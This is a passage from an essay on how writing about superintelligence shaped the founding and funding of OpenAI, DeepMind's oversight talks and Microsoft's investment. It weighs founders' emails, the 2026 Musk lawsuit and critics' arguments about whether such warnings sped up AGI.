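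Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He left the board the following February.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted Musk's terms, but then refused them, putting the laboratory's largest source of money at risk. The reason they gave was the danger that Musk, their own backer, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In many ways the dispute was ordinary for a start-up, including the refusal to work under a domineering boss. The founders also argued about shares, titles and how many hours Musk would work, and Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of making money within two to three years had kept them from raising the question of control sooner.

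OpenAI published the letter in 2024 to use against Musk and, like any company in a lawsuit, published what helped its case. The letter is still more trustworthy than the commentary around it, because Brockman and Sutskever wrote it in private, years before anyone sued.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which had already added money to Musk's safety research programme, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He hoped to influence how the laboratory governed itself at an early and important stage.

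Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He did not think OpenAI could have needed the money, so he concluded that the two organisations were exchanging endorsements, with OpenAI gaining a reputation as a safety project and Open Philanthropy gaining a board seat. A commenter in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* agreed that OpenAI did not depend on the grant, and recalled Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with "no worries if not".

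The money probably mattered more than either of them thought. In 2017 outsiders still believed that OpenAI had $1 billion in backing, but its non-profit had received only $133.2 million by the end of 2021. If Open Philanthropy paid the whole $30 million, it gave more than a fifth of that total, and nearly as much as Musk did.

Karnofsky also seems to have used his position. Altman told Zilis in September 2017 that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. OpenAI dropped the plan that month, mainly because the talks with Musk had collapsed. In March 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board, it created a for-profit company with a limit on investors' returns.

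The risk argument explains almost all of Open Philanthropy's side of this deal, since it was a grant-maker with nothing to sell. Like Jaan Tallinn when he invested in DeepMind, it funded a laboratory building AI because it feared what AI might do. Both therefore risked speeding up the technology they feared. Karnofsky accepted that, other things being equal, faster progress leaves people less time to prepare, so the grant made sense only if a voice on the board did more good than the $30 million did harm by speeding up the work. OpenAI's need for money and respectability is enough to explain its side.

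### The promise to stop competing

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk the draft of the OpenAI Charter, which included a promise few ordinary companies would make. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". A typical trigger for the promise might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". Musk answered, "Sounds fine."

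One answer to Bostrom's race model is for a laboratory to drop out at the right moment. That leaves one fewer team in the race, so the leading team can slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

Brockman had given the reasoning more bluntly in an email to Musk that January, writing that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." But he wrote this in a list of ways for OpenAI to keep the "moral high ground", which he called its biggest tool. A promise to put safety before victory would also appeal to recruits and donors, and OpenAI gave up nothing by making it in 2018, when nobody was close to AGI.

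The promise had a large gap, because OpenAI itself would decide which projects were value-aligned. DeepMind was the most likely to build AGI first, and OpenAI's leaders had spent two years telling one another that its victory would be a disaster, so they would have had trouble deciding that it qualified. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it thought safety advocacy alone would not be enough. That required OpenAI to keep racing until the promise took effect.

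OpenAI mentioned the promise to investors in the March 2019 draft announcing its for-profit company, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if that left them with less, or nothing.

### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind's founders also worried about a single company, their owner Google, controlling AGI. Before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built, according to 1843 magazine, whose report 9to5Google summarised. The magazine relied on an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

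Musk attended the board's only meeting, in August 2015, although he had agreed seven weeks earlier to Altman's plan for a rival laboratory. The board could hardly discuss DeepMind's secrets if its members might be competitors, which would have given Google and DeepMind a practical reason to look for an alternative.

That autumn, as Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, DeepMind's founders began negotiating for independent oversight. The talks lasted more than five years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had asked for, among other things, a legal structure like that of a non-profit, because they did not think a single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing.

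Founders who sell a company often want their independence back, whatever they believe about superintelligence, and DeepMind's founders would have gained more control over their budget, staff and research. But they also asked for outsiders to have power over their most valuable invention. Founders who only wanted freedom from Google would not usually ask for that, so the risk argument explains this part of the request better.

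DeepMind's expenses are enough to explain Google's refusal. Karpathy told Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing. A company that pays that much will want to own the results, and DeepMind could not easily have found another backer with as many computers. DeepMind stayed inside Google because AI research was so expensive, which was also why OpenAI turned to outside investors.

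In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. Hassabis had by then been trying for about two years to put DeepMind's work under independent oversight, though nothing in their emails suggests that they knew this.

DeepMind's independence is still in dispute. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair, and his successor as head of the laboratory reports directly to Google's chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, reports that several engineers feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

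### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft first offered OpenAI cheap computing in September 2016, with $60 million worth for $10 million. In the proposed terms, it listed its business goals as speeding up deep learning on its Azure cloud service, attracting a new generation of developers, and joint publicity. It also wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" its products, which made Musk feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the demand.

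When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that the two companies would combine OpenAI's research with Azure's computers and keep safety "front and center". His colleagues' private reasons were more commercial. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become very worried after finding that Microsoft was several years behind Google in its ability to train AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal.

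The US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google later made parts of the email public. In them, Scott writes about computing capacity and how much Google's search and email services had improved. He feared Google as much as Musk did, but because of its products.

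## What founders, witnesses and critics later said the writing caused

In the emails and posts of 2014 to 2019, the people who built and funded AI laboratories rarely cited a book or essay as the reason for a decision. Most of their explicit claims about what the writing caused came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AGI then became a source of fame, money and lawsuits, and nearly every speaker had a reputation or a company to defend.

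### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Farrell (2025) puts it more strongly in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, writing that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize.

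Yudkowsky had spent years warning that AGI would probably kill everyone, so Altman's compliment was also a jab. But Altman was making a serious point too, because he thought AGI would be safest if it arrived soon and improved gradually. On that view, anyone who hurried it along was doing the world a service.

The claim about DeepMind is well supported, since two histories agree that Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel. The claim about OpenAI depends on Altman's word. He knew where to find Yudkowsky's ideas by early 2015, when the head of Yudkowsky's institute read Altman's drafts, but the founders' released emails from that year mention no book. Altman took part in the conversations and may remember things nobody wrote down. He also had something to gain from the claim, because criticism of AI laboratories loses some of its force if the best-known critic helped create them.

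Altman's post is about Yudkowsky, who had persuaded Legg and Tallinn years before *Superintelligence* came out. If Altman is right, most of the credit belongs to writing older than Bostrom's book.

### Yudkowsky, Thiel and Bostrom

In a Twitter thread about the social standing of billionaires, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done mattered by comparison. He blamed Musk in particular for destroying what he saw as a growing spirit of cooperation.

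Some evidence supports Yudkowsky's account. In January 2015 he, Musk, Bostrom and Legg all took part in one session in Puerto Rico, and that August Musk attended a meeting of DeepMind's ethics board while planning a competitor. But large companies had been competing for researchers since 2012, so the cooperation never extended much beyond a small circle. Yudkowsky also has a personal stake in the answer. Having given his career to the warning, he will find it easier to blame the people who misused it than to conclude that it backfired. If OpenAI did as much harm as he thinks, anyone whose writing helped bring about its founding is partly responsible.

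Thiel thought Yudkowsky's influence had reached OpenAI's staff. According to Hagey's biography of Altman, he warned Altman at a party in Los Angeles in November 2023 that "Eliezer has programmed half the people in your company". OpenAI's board fired Altman within days. Hagey published the story in 2025, and whoever told it to her already knew about the firing, so hindsight may have shaped the account. Thiel had himself supported the influence he was complaining about by funding Yudkowsky's institute for years.

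The staff's response doesn't fit Thiel's description very well. The board said Altman had not been candid with it, and employees threatened to leave en masse unless he came back. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay of December 2025, asks whether their loyalty to Altman outweighed their wish to save humanity. Some of them may have thought Altman was the more careful choice. But if Yudkowsky really had programmed half the company, more of them would probably have sided with a board that was trying to restrain its chief executive.

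Bostrom has since commented more on AI than on what his readers did. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports on an interview Bostrom gave The London Standard in September 2025. He was "quite impressed by the speed" of recent progress and thought the world was on track for AGI. He also thought that completely reorganising society "could be a positive thing". Bostrom had advised people to go slowly, but in Al-Sibai's account he offered no view on whether *Superintelligence* had helped to speed things up.

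### What the trial settled

Several of OpenAI's founders testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit in April and May 2026. Musk had already testified that Larry Page's attitude was the reason OpenAI existed. Altman took the stand on 12 May and rejected the accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he said that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He also testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, to control it through a majority stake or a merger with Tesla, and to have that control pass to his children when he died.

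The 2017 emails support Altman's account of the majority stake. But Musk and Altman each told the court that he cared about safety and the other wanted money and power. The case was about what Musk's donations were for and whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose, so neither man had a legal reason to mention Bostrom's book. Their silence about Bostrom on the witness stand is therefore not evidence that he had no influence.

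Neither Musk nor Altman is an ideal witness. Musk had to admit that he gave $38 million, after claiming for years that he had given more. His lawyers attacked Altman's honesty with testimony from Sutskever, the former technology chief Mira Murati and the former board member Helen Toner. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, reported that the board pressed Altman on a call after his firing to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call said he told the board, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not remember saying this but did not deny it.

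An email released as evidence is more useful than the two men's recollections. On 1 October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3, small enough to run on a home computer, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. In the passage Willison reproduces, Altman said he thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

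In 2015 Altman presented openness as a way to spread power. Seven years later he proposed it as a way to keep competitors out. This was probably ordinary commercial strategy, but a founder who believed Bostrom's race model, in which the danger grows with the number of teams, would also want fewer new teams. OpenAI's secrecy a few years earlier is also consistent with both motives.

On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk had filed in 2024, four years after his last contribution, and the jurors never got to the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The verdict therefore doesn't settle why anyone founded OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*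 lists, among other questions left open, whether Microsoft had aided a breach and whether Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS (2026) reported. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which he had to sue was a question of fact, according to Fortune (2026).

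### The case that the warnings sped up AGI

O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks Bostrom's main achievement was a book that "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, likewise describe an idea that was once confined to science fiction and now shapes debate in technology, politics and the media, though researchers still dispute whether AI could escape human control. Respectability helps people trying to build AGI as well as those worried about it, because a warning that AGI might end the world implies that someone could build it. After 2014, a founder looking for money could point to an Oxford philosopher who took the goal seriously.

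The warnings also drew people into AI work. Dario Amodei read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book predicting that machines would overtake the human brain, and in 2007 he told a friend that this could happen within their lifetimes, according to a New York Times profile quoted in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026). By 27 October 2013 he was debating strategy with Yudkowsky and others. He was worried about superintelligence before he worked on language models, and he went on to lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then co-founded Anthropic. His case is weak evidence for the influence of Bostrom's book, which came out nine months after the debate.

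Émile Torres, a philosopher and now a fierce critic of the AI companies, describes how a warning can end up recruiting people. Torres read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in about 2006 and was horrified by the future it described. Torres then read an earlier Kurzweil book, which gave a planet at humanity's stage a "better than even chance" of surviving its own technology, and wondered whether people should build such things at all. Over time, however, *The Singularity Is Near* persuaded Torres that nothing could stop them, so it was sensible to embrace that future. Ten years later Torres was working as Kurzweil's research assistant. Torres has since rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and is raising money for an institute to oppose it, so the story of a conversion suits Torres's present cause. Still, Altman also reasoned from inevitability to building in his May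 2015 email to Musk.

The third part of the case is the argument for being first. Quillette (2024) sets Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage beside Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and compares that advantage to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1945. Farrell, a political scientist, thinks this reasoning also reached Washington. He writes that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon, and that they denied China the most advanced chips mainly for that reason. His evidence is off-the-record conversations, which nobody else can check.

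In his review of *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker's book about Silicon Valley's visions of the future, Farrell compares those visions to Calvinism. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save so hard that they supplied the capital for modern industry. Farrell suggests that hope and dread about superintelligence may similarly have spurred people to create models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive, though he adds, "Perhaps not."

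Altman has unintentionally given the acceleration argument some support. In an interview with Garry Tan, who now has his old job at Y Combinator, he recalled that the founders "got very close to not starting OpenAI" (transcript at The Singju Post). He said that AGI sounded crazy, DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead, and the decision was "kind of coin flippy" through 2015. He may be exaggerating the odds against OpenAI, as founders often do, but if the decision really was that close, a modest influence could have changed it.

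Even if Bostrom's book made the founders more likely to start OpenAI, they might have started it anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that they had a 50% chance of going ahead after reading it and would have had a 40% chance otherwise. OpenAI would then exist in five of ten such worlds, and in four of those five it would have existed without the book. So, given that OpenAI does exist, there is a one in five chance that it would not have existed without the book. The same reasoning applies to the other influences on the founders that year, including Musk's quarrel with Page and Sutskever's willingness to leave Google.

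### The replies

One could reply that deep learning would have attracted the money regardless of what philosophers wrote, because Google, Facebook and Baidu were spending heavily on it before Bostrom's book came out.

Defenders of the acceleration argument can answer that these companies were mostly buying better image search and speech recognition, and that AGI was a different and much stranger goal. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," Altman said in January 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he remembered pursuing AGI as "cancelable", meaning that it could ruin a career. The article also dates his pursuit of Sutskever to 2014, although he proposed the laboratory to Musk only in May 2015.

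Altman's memory makes the founders sound brave, but it is only half right. AGI still lacked respectability in 2014, and academics may have found the goal embarrassing, but it was no longer short of money. Google bought DeepMind, whose declared purpose was to build AGI, in January of that year. AGI had lacked both respectability and money in 2010, when the people around Yudkowsky found DeepMind its first investor.

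Some people accept that the warnings sped up AI development but think the result was still good, because AGI was coming anyway and it is better for worried people to build it than an advertising company or a hedge fund. OpenAI's record only partly supports this argument. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed that OpenAI avert a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body akin to NATO. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and how it would win (The New Yorker, quoted in Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*).

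That is one man's recollection of meetings nine years earlier, given after he had left, but it matches emails from the period, in which OpenAI's leaders worried about losing to DeepMind at least as much as about safety. A laboratory founded by worried people still has to compete for money and staff, and they may lose that worry as they compete. Amodei's group eventually left to start Anthropic, which can be seen either as the more careful people reasserting themselves or as another team joining the race.

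More recently, worried founders have made some sacrifices. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on the same day Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence could get ahead of people. A firm indifferent to the danger would probably not accept a six-week delay, but six weeks is a small sacrifice if the danger is extinction. Altman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that September, thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

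### Science fiction read in youth

The historian Jill Lepore traces the ambitions of technology billionaires to much earlier reading. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026, is about a world in which machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent. Penguin, the publisher, writes on its page for the book that the architects of this world "drew their ideas not from science, but from science fiction". A review in Business Standard (2026) quotes her charge that they were "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals".

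The biographical evidence for science fiction's influence is good but limited. Gal Beckerman's review of Lepore for The Atlantic, translated in ifeng's *《大西洋月刊》：马斯克、蒂尔 、阿尔特曼如何误读了科幻小说* (2026), reports that Musk read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels at ten and Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* a few years later. In 2018 he sent a copy of *Foundation* into space in a Tesla. In 2009 Thiel steered his venture fund towards what he called science-fiction investments, including robots and AI. That was a year before the fund backed DeepMind and five years before Bostrom's book, so the dates are consistent with science fiction having influenced Thiel. But he was also appearing on stage with Yudkowsky in 2009, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

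The dates fit Musk less well. He was ten in about 1981. If Metz and colleagues are right that he had never considered the danger of superintelligent machines before his lunch with Hassabis in 2012, he didn't get the idea from three decades of science fiction. Science fiction may have prepared him to believe it, as his talk of the *Terminator* films in 2014 suggests.

Childhood science fiction also doesn't distinguish OpenAI's founders from other technology executives. Bill Gates loved Robert Heinlein's novels as a teenager, and Jeff Bezos watched *Star Trek* over and over, but neither founded anything like OpenAI in 2015. According to Harvard FAS, Lepore counts Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk among the handful of billionaires steering the artificial state. In 2015 Altman and Musk were warning about superintelligence, and two years later Zuckerberg called such warnings irresponsible. Science fiction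 might explain why all of them found intelligent machines exciting, but it can't explain why they disagreed about the danger or why OpenAI began when it did.

Lepore's idea about misreading is more helpful than her reading list because it applies just as well to Bostrom. *Superintelligence* is also a cautionary tale, and some of its admirers treated it as a reason to build AI.

In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she also uses an argument from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang to explain why executives are drawn to Bostrom's story of a machine that wipes out humanity to make paperclips. Chiang argued that the modern corporation already pursues a single goal without remorse or pity. On this view, executives fear machines that would behave like their own companies, and there is no particular reason to expect real machines to do so. This is a clever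 point about psychology, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, whose machine seeks resources because they help with almost any goal, whoever programmed it. If Chiang were right, executives in general should find Bostrom's argument persuasive, and Page and Zuckerberg did not.

### Talk of doom as a source of power

O'Sullivan gives a political explanation, calling the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about working conditions, surveillance and corporate accountability into puzzles about a distant future. He says it also presents the people who build AI as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge sums of capital and very little oversight.

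Karen Hao reached a related conclusion in *Empire of AI* (2025), though she credits the founders with more sincerity. She argues that OpenAI's mission may have begun as real idealism but became an effective way to gather talent, capital and authority, partly because it was vague enough to justify almost anything. Her reporting includes people who plainly believed in the mission. Slashdot summarises an account, apparently hers, in which Sutskever seemed "consumed" by thoughts of what AGI would do to civilisation.

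Scott Alexander, who was recommending Bostrom's book before OpenAI existed, disputes the cruder claim that companies invented the danger to boost their stock or get regulators to ban smaller competitors. He says their leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and the dates support him. Amodei was debating Yudkowsky in 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, and Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity nine months before OpenAI's launch.

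Alexander adds that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Yoshua Bengio, who had doubted Bostrom's argument in 2015, began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 to warn about AI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

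This refutes the idea that the warnings were invented as marketing, but not O'Sullivan's claim about what the talk does for companies. Most of Alexander's evidence is about what people believed, and a sincere belief can still benefit the person who holds it. The founders' 2017 letters fit both accounts. Brockman and Sutskever seem to have sincerely feared an AGI dictatorship, and their remedy was for the right people, including themselves, to stay in charge.

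O'Sullivan is less convincing about particular investments. He says the belief that AGI will be humanity's last invention "explains why Microsoft would invest $13 billion in OpenAI", but Microsoft's executives privately justified the first of those investments, in 2019, by their fear of falling behind Google. His description of superintelligence as a theoretical concern also soon became dated. Within a year of his essay, an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

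O'Sullivan says the guardians' role requires minimal regulation, but he also complains that President Biden's executive order on AI put its most forceful obligations on the largest models, which OpenAI and its closest competitors were training. If the companies spread the fear of superintelligence to escape oversight, the strategy worked badly.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru offer a broader version of the argument. They coined the term TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs, from transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans with technology, to longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, offers the idea as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, Torres and Gebru count Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz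 and the investor Marc Andreessen among the billionaires who hold such beliefs or share their vision of the future, and say these billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It explains rather little about the events of 2014 and 2015. Andreessen has ridiculed the fear of superintelligence and Tallinn has spent a fortune addressing the risk, so a category that contains both men can't explain why some rich people read Bostrom and acted. OpenAI's early donors also gave only a tiny fraction of the tens of billions, which came later, if at all. The label does draw attention to how far these ideas predate Bostrom. Amodei's reading of Kurzweil in 2007 is better evidence for Torres's account than for any claim about *Superintelligence*.

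### Taking the book away

The claim that *Superintelligence* sped up AGI requires a decision that would have come out differently without the book, even with Yudkowsky's essays, Musk's lunch with Hassabis, Altman's request for AI start-ups and Google's purchase of DeepMind unchanged. The most convincing evidence would be a draft or message from 2015 in which Altman or Musk hesitates and is then persuaded by something from Bostrom. None of the released emails shows this. The claim would also have to account for the people whom the book put off. A researcher who read it and decided not to work on AGI would have slowed progress a little, and probably left no record of the decision.

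Anyone who says Bostrom's book made no difference must also show that another organisation would have done what OpenAI did at about the same time. Google is the obvious candidate, because its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and it had far more computers. But Google released a chatbot to the public only after ChatGPT had succeeded. Without OpenAI, the public race might therefore have started later, though nobody knows whether by months or years. Such a delay would show that OpenAI mattered, but not whether it would have been founded without the book.

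Defending the worried founders as the safer choice would require comparing them with AI laboratory leaders who were not worried, such as Yann LeCun at Facebook. That comparison would be messy because Facebook's later decisions were partly reactions to OpenAI's.

Testing the claim in Altman's post about Yudkowsky means imagining a history with much more removed. Without Yudkowsky, Legg might never have taken superintelligence seriously, DeepMind's founders would have needed another way to reach Thiel, and Tallinn would have had little reason to spend money on AI. These losses would have come when hardly anyone else would pay for AGI research. But Hinton's group in Toronto did not depend on any of these people, and its image recognition results would still have led Google, Microsoft and Baidu to bid for the group in 2012.
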